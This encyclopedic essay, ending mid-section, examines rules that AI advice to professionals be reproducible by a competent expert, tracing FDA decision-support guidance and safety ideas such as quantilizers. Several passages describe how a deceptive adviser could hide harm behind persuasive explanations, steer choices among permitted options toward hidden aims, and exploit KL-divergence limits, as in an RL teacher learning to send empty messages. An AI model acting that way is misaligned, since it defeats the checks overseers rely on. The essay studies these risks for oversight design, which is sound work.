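# Requiring that AI advice be something a competent expert could reproduce

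## What the requirement says and where it was tried

A reproducibility requirement for AI advice is a proposed rule that a system advising professionals may recommend only what the expert it advises could have arrived at independently. The idea predates today's language models. In December 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration included a version of it in *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software*, a draft guidance for makers of medical software. Under the draft, a person using a program that recommends a diagnosis or treatment would need to be capable of arriving at the same advice "on his or her own", without "relying primarily" on the program. Software that met this and a few other conditions would not be regulated as a medical device.

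The FDA wrote the sentence to interpret a statute. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a medical device. One kind is clinical decision support, meaning programs that help a clinician decide about a patient. Such a program falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system such as an electrocardiograph.
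2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

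All four criteria depend on what the software is intended for, so a developer can satisfy the fourth by making review possible, whether or not busy doctors actually review the advice.

The sentence about reaching the same recommendation comes from the FDA's reading of the fourth criterion. The FDA wanted developers to explain the software's purpose, its intended user (ultrasound technicians and vascular surgeons are the examples), the inputs behind the recommendation, and the rationale. The sources for the recommendation had to be public, like practice guidelines and published studies, and the user had to be able to access them easily and understand them. The programs the FDA expected to pass were modest. One reminds a doctor to order liver tests before starting a patient on a statin. Another suggests raising the oxygen setting on a ventilator by a fixed step when a blood gas reading falls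 within a certain range. Nearly all of them match a patient to a rule already set by a professional body or stated on a drug label.

A program that fails the test is a device, which the FDA may regulate but does not automatically ban. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019), a notice in the US government's Federal Register, lists premarket clearance and premarket approval among the requirements for devices. Clearance generally means showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale, while approval means submitting evidence that the product itself is safe and effective. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) lists the documentation that software makers should submit so that the agency can evaluate safety and effectiveness. Under the 2017 sentence, developers thus had to submit such evidence if their programs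 gave advice the doctor could not have reached alone, but not otherwise. The limit now proposed for AI systems is stricter because it would rule out the advice itself.

### Three readings of one sentence

It is unclear whether the FDA wanted the user to reach the recommendation without the software's answer or only to check that answer. "On his or her own" suggests a doctor who has not seen the answer, and so does one of the draft's examples. Software that estimates fractional flow reserve (a measure of how far a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow) from CT images stays a device, and the FDA comments that the user "could not independently derive" the analysis. But "without relying primarily" allows some reliance on the software, and the demand for accessible and understandable sources makes most sense if the user will read them and follow them to the answer. The statute requires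 only that the professional can review the basis for a recommendation, which a doctor might do by opening the guideline and confirming that the recommendation matches it.

The sentence could require at least three things. Each refers to an *intended expert*, the kind of competent professional the developer means the advice for, with a stated level of training, information, tools and time.

*Unaided reproduction* is the most demanding. The expert, given the same case but not the advice, would reach the same recommendation with at least a stated probability. For a recommendation $r$ and a threshold $p$, the condition is

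$$P(\text{expert recommends } r \mid \text{case, information, tools, time}) \geq p.$$

The point of this reading is that the advice does not appear to the right of the bar, so an excellent explanation cannot help a recommendation pass.

In *guided reconstruction*, the expert sees the AI's advice and its stated basis, and can work through to the same recommendation without relying on the AI's authority. The basis may contain a connection the expert would never have thought of, but the expert may not use "the system found this" as a step in the reasoning.

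In *checking*, the expert confirms that a recommendation is right, for example with a test or a proof checker, without being able to derive it. Someone who is told that 8,633 is 89 times 97 can confirm it with one multiplication without knowing how to factor other numbers. A check can reject good advice or accept bad advice, and anyone who relies on it needs to know how often each error happens.

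These readings test different things. Unaided reproduction depends on the recommendation and the case, so a program that prints the correct drug name and nothing else can pass. Guided reconstruction depends on the recommendation and its explanation, so a developer can turn a failure into a pass by explaining better. Checking requires a good enough test, and in medicine there is often none until after the treatment. The *strict rule* requires all advice to pass unaided reproduction, and much of the dispute over reproducibility is about whether to adopt that rule or something looser.

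Before anyone can apply any of the readings, somebody has to settle some particulars. The 2017 draft left most of them open.

- Which expert? The developer names the intended user, and the choice matters a great deal. The FDA applied almost the same sentence to software for patients, while conceding that patients and professionals can follow different kinds of explanation. Even within one specialty, "competent" might mean the typical practitioner or the best in the country.
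- What information? The expert gets the patient's record, presumably, but it is less clear how much of the medical literature comes with it. A system might combine two published papers that no practising doctor has read together. Both papers are public. Whether the doctor "could have" made the connection depends on whether the rule counts what is in the library or what is in the doctor's head.
- Which tools? A calculator seems harmless and so does a literature search. But if the expert may consult a second AI system as strong as the first, the requirement is empty, because the expert can reproduce anything by asking again.
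- How much time? An expert with a ten-minute appointment can reach much less than one with a free month. With unlimited time, it is hard to name a sound recommendation that a competent person could never have reached.
- What probability of agreement? Competent doctors disagree. Suppose that for some patient half of all oncologists would choose drug A, three in ten drug B and two in ten drug C. With $p$ at 0.5 only A passes, and the rule becomes an instruction to follow the majority. With $p$ at 0.2 all three pass. Nor can $p$ sink too low, since an expert picking blindly from ten plausible drugs hits any given one a tenth of the time.

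The requirement also depends on what counts as the *same* recommendation. Two doctors may agree on a class of drug but choose different drugs, or list the same options but rank them differently. Experts will agree less often when more of the details have to match.

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, a trade group, had already considered some of these particulars in its voluntary guidelines for software that developers wanted to keep outside FDA regulation. Health Data Management's *Industry group issues its clinical decision support guidelines* describes three pillars: transparent software, competent human intervention, and enough time for the clinician to review the basis of a recommendation. According to Healthcare Dive, one question developers should ask is whether the intended user is competent to make the clinical decision in the first place. The guidelines therefore cover expertise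 and time, but without numbers, and they don't address the probability of agreement.

All three readings compare the software with a person in some way. They differ from repeatability, which means that software gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Engineers often call that "reproducibility" too. A perfectly repeatable program could recommend the same drug for the same patient a thousand times without any doctor being able to say why. Conversely, language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so two runs on one case may give different answers, yet a competent doctor might have reached either one unaided.

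### One case under each reading

A useful test case in the draft is software that suggests platinum-based chemotherapy for BRCA-positive patients, consistent with the drug's labeling. The FDA lists this software among the programs that would not be devices. BRCA-positive patients carry a harmful mutation in one of two genes that help cells repair their DNA, and platinum drugs attack tumors by damaging DNA.

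If the intended expert is a medical oncologist with the patient's record, the test result, the drug label, the current guidelines and a quarter of an hour, the suggestion passes unaided reproduction at any reasonable threshold, because most such oncologists would presumably think of platinum without prompting. It fails if the intended expert is a family doctor with the same record and no reference works, because few would think of it. The suggestion can still pass guided reconstruction, because the family doctor can read the test result and the label and see that one leads to the other. Anyone who can read the label can also easily check that the suggestion agrees with it, but nobody can check beforehand whether the drug will work in this patient.

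Compare an invented program that recommends preventive treatment on the strength of a genomic risk score. The program looks at several thousand positions in the patient's genome. At each position $i$ it counts the copies $g_i$ of a particular variant (0, 1 or 2), multiplies by a weight $w_i$, and adds everything up:

$$S = \sum_i w_i g_i.$$

If $S$ passes a cutoff, the program recommends treatment. The company estimated the weights from its own patient data and has not published them.

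No doctor would arrive at $S$ alone, but unaided reproduction only requires that a doctor could reach the same recommendation, by any route. The program passes for a patient whose mother and sister both had the disease, because many specialists would recommend preventive treatment without the score, but it fails for a patient with a high score and no family history. This variation is awkward for a regulator, who has to classify the same software once for all its users.

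Guided reconstruction fails for every patient as long as the weights are secret. If the company publishes them, a doctor with a computer can redo the sum and get the same number, but may still have no idea why position 1,204 carries three times the weight of position 1,205. Whether the doctor has then reconstructed the recommendation is debatable. The doctor takes the statistical fit behind the weights on trust, but an oncologist who follows a drug label also takes the trials behind it on trust. Reconstruction has to stop somewhere, so a rule that requires it has to specify what kind of source it can stop at. The FDA's answer in 2017 was a public source whose meaning the user understands. That answer is defensible, but it favors findings that have been around long enough to be included in guidelines.

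A secret score can be checked in the same way as a published one, by computing it for patients whose outcomes are known and seeing whether those with high scores fell ill about as often as predicted. This doesn't require understanding the weights. It gives confidence in the score across a group, but nothing specific to an individual patient.

Legally, the genomic program would have failed the first criterion, before the sentence about reaching the same recommendation applied. The FDA treated software that interprets genetic variations to determine a patient's risk of disease as failing that criterion because of the kind of data it analyzes. In two other examples in the draft, the programs remain devices because of secrecy. One uses an algorithm undisclosed to the user to decide which class of blood pressure drug will work best. The other feeds laboratory results into a proprietary algorithm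 and recommends a specific radiation treatment, without giving the professional a basis to review.

### What became of the sentence

The sentence never took effect. The FDA had marked the draft "Not for Implementation" and invited comments, many of which were hostile. Nobody therefore knows how the requirement would have affected software makers or doctors.

The American Medical Informatics Association, which represents more than 5,500 specialists in health data, objected in a letter to the agency. AMIA (2018) called the fourth criterion ambiguous and hard to build into product development, and pointed out that few of the FDA's examples illustrated a failure of it. Its main worry was machine learning. It wrote that "no amount of inspection time" would let a clinician review the reasoning of a trained neural network, a multivariate regression or fuzzy logic as the draft required. This is a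 strong point about neural networks, but it seems overstated for regressions, since a doctor can work through one with a dozen published coefficients on a pocket calculator. AMIA still wanted oversight of such software, and asked the FDA to discuss standards for transparency and performance. It suggested discussing descriptions of the underlying data, plain-language accounts of an algorithm's logic, public access to development data, and ways for users to test an algorithm on comparable data of their own. The last of these is checking, in the sense above, and the plain-language accounts later appeared in the FDA's own text.

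Companies mostly objected to other points. In *Industry Raises Concerns with FDA Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, Mulero (2018) collected objections from vendors of electronic health records, device makers and trade associations. The demand for public sources drew the most concerted opposition. The records company athenahealth argued that the information should be available to the user, whether or not it is public. AdvaMed, a device industry group, wanted transparency about the information underlying a recommendation but not about the algorithm. Some also complained that the draft ignored how much harm a wrong recommendation could do. The Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society raised a practical objection that bears on the choice of expert. It said that vendors would find it very challenging to label the intended users of their software, because customers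 adapt the software after they buy it.

These comments mostly did not address the strict rule. Athenahealth's complaint is compatible with it, because a doctor might be able to reach a recommendation alone from documents that the vendor supplies privately. AMIA complained that a neural network's reasoning is impossible to review. That is a problem for guided reconstruction, but the network's recommendation can easily pass unaided reproduction if any doctor would make the same one.

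After considering the comments, the FDA published a second draft on 27 September 2019 that dropped both the sentence and the demand for public sources. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2019), developers would now describe the data behind the algorithm and explain its logic in plain language, and machine learning software could qualify if the professional could evaluate the basis of its recommendations. The agency also added a risk scale. It would not enforce device requirements against software that only informs a professional about a non-serious condition, even if the professional cannot review the basis of the software's recommendations.

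The FDA's second draft changed the wording but was still ambiguous. Lenz (2019), in *FDA Issues a Second Draft Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*, a commentary from another law firm, read the decisive factor as whether the health care provider can independently confirm the output using the same inputs and basis. That is close to guided reconstruction, and stricter than a duty to describe the software. The National Center for Health Research objected that plain-language descriptions were not enough. It argued that nobody could tell from them whether a professional would become overly dependent on the software, and that software using AI would need a detailed account of the components that went into the model. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (Brennan, 2020), device makers and hospitals, including the Mayo Clinic, ask the FDA to clarify when software "informs" a clinical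 decision and when it "drives" one, since the new draft made regulation depend on the distinction.

FDA issued the final version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* on 28 September 2022. Under its fourth criterion, software should give professionals enough information to rely on their own judgment: the inputs, a summary of the logic or methods, the data, the results of validation studies, and anything missing or unusual in the individual patient's record. The agency was stricter about the form of the output. It counted a single specific recommendation, or even a risk score for one disease, as directing the doctor rather than supporting them, so software that gave either one failed the third criterion. The agency's reason was automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion because a machine made it.

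The FDA issued a revision on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of that size. The agency reissued the text, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), on 29 January with a minor correction. It keeps the statutory phrase about independently reviewing the basis for recommendations and recommends much the same disclosures as in 2022, now at a level of detail that suits the intended user. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time for the review. A program that monitors patient records for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device, even if its makers explain it well.

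The revision is more lenient about software that gives a single answer. Where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), illustrate the limits with a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test. The agency will not enforce the device requirements for that program. If the same program predicted events in the next 24 hours, it would fail the fourth criterion because it would leave too little time. If it also used genomic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation, it would fail the first two criteria because of those inputs.

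The 2017 draft limited the conclusions that unregulated software could offer to those the user could reach alone. The 2026 guidance has no such restriction, but it still restricts the inputs. The relevance of patient information to care needs support from what the FDA calls "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and textbooks. A program may combine accepted facts in a way that no doctor would have thought of, provided it explains the basis for its conclusion, but it counts as a device if it starts from a fact whose relevance the profession has not yet accepted.

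Two very similar programs in the guidance show how much of the basis for its advice a program must lay out. Each searches a database of clinical studies for patients like the one at hand and ranks authorized treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program passes because it identifies the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study, explains the basis of the ranking, and points to the studies that best match the patient. A doctor could therefore retrace the ranking from the evidence. The depression program fails because its makers withhold the full reports and do not identify the closest studies or the warnings on the drug labels, so a doctor could only accept or reject the ranking.

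That pair looks like guided reconstruction. Other parts of the FDA guidance require less. Developers can describe the method in a general summary, which may only name a family of techniques such as machine learning, along with validation results that help the professional judge how well the software is likely to perform. Nobody can retrace an individual recommendation from such a summary, so a doctor who is satisfied with it is relying in part on tested performance. The guidance allows both ways of reviewing the basis for a recommendation and doesn't favor either. It doesn't specify how many professionals must succeed in the review, and says only that developers may in some cases need to run usability tests to find out whether their design works. Fractional flow reserve is still on the list of devices, but the remark that the user could not independently derive the analysis is gone. The reasons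 now given are the use of a medical image and the specific diagnosis produced.

### Similar tests in auditing and actuarial work

Two older professions, auditing and actuarial work, have written standards for what a colleague should be able to do with someone else's reasoning. International Standard on Auditing 230 requires an auditor to document an audit well enough that an "experienced auditor" with no previous connection to it can understand the procedures, the evidence, the conclusions on significant matters and the main judgments behind those conclusions. The standard defines an experienced auditor as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of auditing standards, the relevant law, the client's business environment and the reporting issues in its industry. The original auditor's spoken explanations are not enough on their own. In the United States, Actuarial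 Standard of Practice No. 41 asks actuaries to identify their data, assumptions and methods clearly enough that another actuary qualified in the same field could objectively assess whether the work is reasonable. Both tests give the second professional the first one's answer and papers, so they are closer to guided reconstruction than to the strict rule. The actuarial test is looser about results, because two actuaries can reach different figures and each find the other's reasonable.

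## The case for allowing only advice the expert could have reached alone

Unlike the tests for auditors and actuaries, the strict rule blocks a lot of advice that an expert would have accepted after a good explanation. Defenders of the rule think the remaining advice is safer in ways that explanations and testing cannot match.

The main argument for the strict rule is that any mistakes it lets through are probably ones the profession has met before. Hospitals know from long experience that doctors confuse drugs with similar names, misplace a decimal point in a dose or settle on a diagnosis too early, so pharmacists check prescriptions, software flags doses above a maximum and colleagues give second opinions. These defenses are responses to human mistakes and may work badly against other kinds. If an AI system recommends an odd combination of drugs because of a quirk in its training data,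 the pharmacist may have nothing to check it against. Under the strict rule, a bad recommendation gets through only if a fair share of competent doctors would have made it too.

The rule also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. A doctor who follows advice they could have reached alone can defend it later with medical reasons, and can't claim that the question was beyond them. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, make a related argument by imagining that Facebook ranked posts with handwritten code and that somebody added a line cutting the popularity of an ethnic minority by 10%. A court could find the line, the person who wrote it and the managers above them. Because Facebook uses a large neural network instead, they complain, the company can blame "The Algorithm". The rule wouldn't make a network easier to inspect. It would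 only ensure that a competent person could disagree with the advice, and a doctor who signs off forty recommendations an hour may never do so. The hospital could then blame the doctor for a decision that the software really made.

People who worry about very capable AI are more concerned about deception than about either of these. Suppose a system had a goal its developers never intended and could foresee consequences that its users could not. It might recommend a plan with a hidden harmful effect and write a persuasive case for it. Guided reconstruction gives some protection, but the expert is working from an explanation that the system wrote. Under the strict rule, a persuasive explanation cannot help the plan pass. A serious drawback is that the rule would also block good surprises, including moves like AlphaGo's Move 37 in the game of Go.

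### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture, an AI safety company that Leahy, Alfour and Sid Black founded in London, published the fullest version of this view in February 2023. *Cognitive Emulation* proposed building systems that think in human ways and have roughly human abilities. They should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." A strong human player recognizes familiar patterns, considers a few promising moves and looks some way ahead. The program AlphaZero, in contrast, became much stronger than any human by playing against itself, and nobody wrote down the ideas it uses.

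Emulation here means reproducing the steps of human reasoning, in whatever kind of program, rather than copying the brain's neurons. Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody knows how, which covers most of modern machine learning and a good deal of human intuition. It wanted engineers to use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where they used it. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) turned this into limits on design. The company would not try to build the most intelligent model possible, create autonomous agents, rely on large black boxes, or train a whole system end to end toward a goal. It would split a human task into explicit steps and use small, specialized models for individual steps, so that users could read and edit the procedure.

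Conjecture's safety argument was that we know roughly under which conditions human thinking works tolerably well, and that laws and institutions implicitly assume human limits. It did not claim that people are inherently safe, but a system built this way should at least fail in human ways. The proposal's test of success is whether emulations could replace the people in any arrangement without drastically changing how it behaves. The company admitted that malicious or careless users could still do enormous damage. It also admitted that its path to powerful AI was slower than training ever larger models, and compared the difference to the one between AlphaZero and Deep Blue, an older chess program that took far more manual work and played far worse.

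Cognitive Emulation and the strict rule overlap but are not the same. An opaque neural network that suggests the usual drug can pass the strict rule, but it fails as an emulation because nobody knows how it reached the suggestion. An emulated oncologist running a thousand times faster than a real one could fail the strict rule, because it could spend the equivalent of a week on a ten-minute case and give advice that no oncologist would have reached in ten minutes.

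The proposal drew many skeptical comments. The best known came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years. Conjecture had written that we have a lot of experience building safe and beneficial systems out of people. Wei Dai replied that we don't know how to do this, that nobody seems able to build a corporation or an economy whose most powerful leaders don't behave like film villains, and that even organizations devoted to AI safety were racing to build more capable systems. Another reader answered that food and medicine are much safer than in Victorian times, and a third responded with a list of drugs that regulators had to withdraw.

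This objection seriously weakens Cognitive Emulation as a plan for the whole world, because ordinary human ambition is enough to produce a dangerous race. It is less damaging to a rule for professional advice. The case for the strict rule depends only on doctors' mistakes being better known and better contained than those of an AI system, and medicine has licensing boards, malpractice law and clinical trials to contain them. The objection would be stronger for an AI that advises heads of companies or governments, whose usual choices are often what people fear.

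An amateur chess player raised a different problem in a comment. The player relied mostly on an intuition about good moves that couldn't be taught in words, along with a little looking ahead, and AlphaZero seemed to play in much the same way. If that is right, a system can be good at chess for human reasons and still be impossible to follow. The strict rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on reasons.

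Much of the remaining criticism was practical. Conjecture had withheld technical details because other companies were racing, and several readers said they could not tell whether there was a plan without those details. Three others, in a joint list of questions, doubted that understanding a system would make its future abilities predictable. They pointed out that a complete understanding of a two-year-old's brain would not reveal what that person could do at thirty. Some thought a single human-level system running at human speed would add little, since one can hire a person, and that thousands of fast copies would no longer be reassuringly like a person. Others expected less careful developers to reach powerful AI years earlier.

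The last worry seems to have been justified. By December 2024 Cognitive Emulation was the last of five phases in Leahy and Alfour's roadmap, after a platform for building AI applications, a new programming language and two rounds of scaling up. They presented it as speculative, though they said they had already done a fair amount of work on it. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was closing, and moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. It seems that nobody ever replaced the people in a working organization with emulations to see what changed.

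### A limit on expected harm

The strict rule limits how much harm the adviser can do relative to the experts it imitates, and this advantage doesn't depend on how the adviser thinks.

For a given case, let $h(r)$ be the probability that an expert who hasn't seen the advice recommends $r$, and let $c(r)$ be the harm that results, which is never below zero. The adviser recommends $r$ with probability $a(r)$, and may do so only if $h(r) \geq p$. The argument takes three lines:

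1. If $r$ is permitted, then $h(r)/p \geq 1 \geq a(r)$.
2. If $r$ is forbidden, then $a(r) = 0$, so $a(r) \leq h(r)/p$ in every case.
3. Multiplying by $c(r)$ and adding up over all recommendations gives

$$\sum_r a(r)\,c(r) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{p}\sum_r h(r)\,c(r).$$

The left side is the adviser's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the experts' expected harm. With $p = 0.1$, the adviser's expected harm is at most ten times the experts'.

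Suppose nine doctors in ten would prescribe drug A, which is harmless, and one in ten would prescribe drug B, which seriously injures one patient in a hundred. Without advice, the doctors would seriously injure one patient in a thousand. In the worst case, an adviser that always recommends B would injure one in a hundred, ten times as many. The proof of this tenfold limit does not depend on the adviser's goals or competence, so the limit holds even for a system that is trying to cause harm. The adviser also could not recommend a drug that only one doctor in fifty would choose.

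The derivation assumes that the harm of a recommendation doesn't depend on how many other people receive it, which can be false for a widely used system. An antibiotic that a tenth of doctors prescribe may do little harm, but if software in every hospital recommends it to every patient, resistant bacteria may spread and make the drug useless for everyone.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, gave a similar bound in earlier work on AI agents. Her *Quantilizers* (2016) describes a system that starts from a trusted source of actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The system ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the best fraction $q$, so it never takes any action more than $1/q$ times as often as the source does. According to MIRI's summary of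 this work, *New paper* (2015), the system's expected harm is therefore at most 10 times that of the source if it picks from the top 10%, and at most 100 times if it picks from the top 1%. MIRI adds that no other method with the same guarantee serves the system's goal better.

Quantilizers were proposed because a goal written down by people usually leaves something out. In MIRI's example, a system for curing cancer could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other fatal disease. Humans would hardly ever do this, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to, even if the plan scored very well on the flawed goal.

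Quantilizers and the strict rule treat rare recommendations differently. Suppose a thousand doctors each write a treatment plan, one plan is disastrous, and a ranking mistakenly puts it first. A quantilizer that picks at random from the hundred highest-ranked plans will choose the disastrous one once in a hundred times. The strict rule with $p = 0.1$ never allows it. But if each plan is three pages long, no two will be identical, so the strict rule allows none of them, whereas a quantilizer can still choose one. A quantilizer therefore looks like the more practical way to get the same protection for long or detailed advice, while the strict rule suits decisions with few possible answers.

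### How the limit weakens in use

The ceiling of $1/p$ applies to one decision. If the adviser helps with five unrelated patients, the harms simply add up, and the total is still at most ten times the experts' total when $p$ is 0.1. Decisions that build on one another are more dangerous. Suppose one patient needs five prescriptions over a year. Each time, the adviser chooses a drug that one doctor in ten would choose after reading the patient's record so far. Every step passes, but only one doctor in 100,000 would have prescribed all five drugs, and the five may be dangerous together although each is safe alone. For $n$ linked decisions the ceiling becomes

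$$\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{n},$$

which is 100,000 after five decisions at $p = 0.1$. Taylor ran into the same difficulty, and according to MIRI showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

One remedy is to apply the threshold to the whole plan. This lowers the ceiling back to ten, but few plans pass. If 60% of doctors would agree with the adviser at each of the five steps, only about 8% would follow the whole sequence ($0.6^5 \approx 0.078$), so the plan fails despite majority support at every step. Setting a higher threshold for each step rules out fewer plans in some cases, and with $p = 0.5$ the ceiling after five steps is 32. Experts who see the record also provide some protection. A doctor who finds four unusual drugs on a patient's chart will probably refuse to add a fifth, and if nine in ten would refuse any particular addition, the threshold starts to restrict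 the adviser when the restriction is needed. Developers can also address the problem in training, for example with a method called MONA, which discourages a model from planning over many steps.

An adviser can also influence events by *steering*, which means choosing among acceptable options to suit some other purpose. At a threshold of $p = 0.1$, at most ten recommendations can pass, since their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. A choice among ten options carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information, about as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions. That is little for one patient, but over a thousand decisions it comes to about 3,300 bits. Even if every recommendation looked normal, that would be enough to push a hospital's spending toward one manufacturer, or to do something worse if the system has aims of its own.

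An adviser that chose at random, in the same proportions as the experts, would have no control over the outcome, but it would be no better than an average expert, and there would be little reason to pay for it. An adviser that is free to choose the best of ten acceptable drugs can also use that freedom to steer the outcome. A quantilizer is a compromise, since it chooses at random but only from the better options. A developer could also show the doctor every acceptable option in alphabetical order, so that the doctor makes the choice but loses the benefit of the adviser's ranking. Auditors could also look for patterns, and they will notice if a tenth of doctors prescribe a drug and the adviser recommends it 80% of the time. To find out whether the adviser favors the drug because it works, they will need data on how patients fared, which may take years to collect.

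A different weakness of the rule is that, by design, it allows mistakes that experts share. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave drugs such as flecainide to patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. This was plausible because irregular heartbeats predict sudden death and the drugs suppress them. In 1989 the organizers of a large randomized trial stopped giving flecainide and a similar drug because more patients were dying on them than on a placebo. Under the strict rule, an AI adviser in 1985 could have recommended flecainide freely. The ceiling on harm would have offered little protection, because it is a multiple of the harm experts cause themselves, which was already large.

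Defenders can reply that the patients would have received flecainide anyway, and that the rule is meant to stop AI from adding new kinds of error to medicine, while trials should correct the old ones. They can also point out that with $p = 0.1$, an adviser could have warned against the drug as soon as one cardiologist in ten would have advised against it, without waiting for a majority. I find no equally good reply for the period before that, when the evidence may already support a warning but too few experts have noticed.

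### Estimating what experts would do

The derivation treats $h(r)$ as a known number. In practice someone has to estimate it, and the easiest way is to train a model on past decisions to predict what experts would recommend. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail badly when another AI system optimizes against the prediction.

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, while limiting how far it may drift from a base model that predicts human text. They usually measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each thing the trained model does, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier it was to do that than the base model, then average the results. Keeping the divergence small is supposed to keep the model's behavior close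 to that of the people it learned from.

The flaw is that a careful predictor can't rule out much in a situation it has never seen. Suppose a model has learned from a million cancer prescriptions, all of them cautious, and a new virus appears. The hypothesis that oncologists are always cautious fits the data no better than the hypothesis that they are cautious until this virus appears and then prescribe the highest dose. The predictor gives the second hypothesis less weight because it is more complicated, but no past case is evidence against it. If describing it takes $\Delta$ extra bits, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the simpler one. An adviser whose reward favors high doses can wait for the virus, diverge from the predictor once by about $\Delta$ bits, and from then on recommend whatever its reward favors.

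Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and prefers short ones. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The researchers compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after an enormous amount of driving.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. A trained copy played a teacher, the original model played a student, and the teacher earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher's divergence was capped at either 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, it learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides were silent, staying silent added almost no divergence.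 With 10 nats, the teacher learned to do this only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a polite student with silence, so the trained model had probably moved further from human behavior than the budget suggests. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, since the proof relies on behavior that is simple because it earns the most reward, and silence is simple for other reasons.

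For a single decision, the strict rule is much tighter than these budgets. A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to 2.3 nats, and the predictor will rarely give a tenth of its confidence to a strange hypothesis about oncologists. But five linked decisions at the same threshold correspond to 11.5 nats, which is more than the smaller budget in the experiment. The result is therefore mainly a warning about long sequences of advice, and it supports setting one limit for the whole sequence. Cohen and colleagues recommend such a limit to developers of language models, who usually think about divergence per word. In their experiment, longer conversations had at least as high a proportion of empty replies as shorter ones with the same total budget.

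Cohen and colleagues' own solution is a pessimistic predictor, which they sum up as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about what the experts would do, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses put the chance of a particular prescription at 30%, 20% and 2%, the predictor uses 2%, and the prescription fails a threshold of $p = 0.1$. As long as the true description of the experts is in the set, the estimate is never too high, so anything that passes would also pass with perfect knowledge of the experts, and the ceiling on harm still holds. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help.

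Under the theory's assumptions, requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic predictor for a realistic system. A group of separately trained models might approximate it. Where a catastrophe is possible, though, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. They also concede that any such limit could hold back a superhuman system, and offer their method as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best performance possible.

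## The case for allowing new findings that the expert can rebuild afterwards

Guided reconstruction would allow much of the advice that the strict rule blocks. On this view, the software can have the idea first, as long as the doctor can work through to the recommendation and defend it as their own decision.

### Finding and following

Good answers are often much harder to find than to follow, and the view relies on this difference. Suppose an argument takes eight steps, with ten plausible moves at each step. Someone looking for it may have to try up to $10^8$, or 100 million, sequences of moves, while a reader only has to follow eight steps.

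Real researchers don't search that blindly, but the gap can still be large. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its language model Claude had found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work along the way. Anthropic says two of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined the work to understand it. They didn't need to repeat the 650 failures.

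A thousand papers about a disease form 499,500 pairs. A program could search them all and find one in which the first paper shows that an enzyme drives the disease and the second shows that an existing drug blocks the enzyme. A doctor could then read both papers in an afternoon and check the reasoning. Under the strict rule, the program could not report the pair until enough doctors had made the connection themselves.

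Guided reconstruction keeps most of the accountability that the strict rule is meant to secure, because a doctor who has read both papers can defend the prescription with medical reasons. Knowing why the drug works also lets the doctor spot exceptions they would miss if they knew only the recommendation, such as a patient who has a rare mutation and lacks the enzyme, which makes the drug useless.

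Guided reconstruction removes the strict rule's limit on harm, so protection depends entirely on experts rejecting bad advice when they work through it.

### A proof that nobody had read

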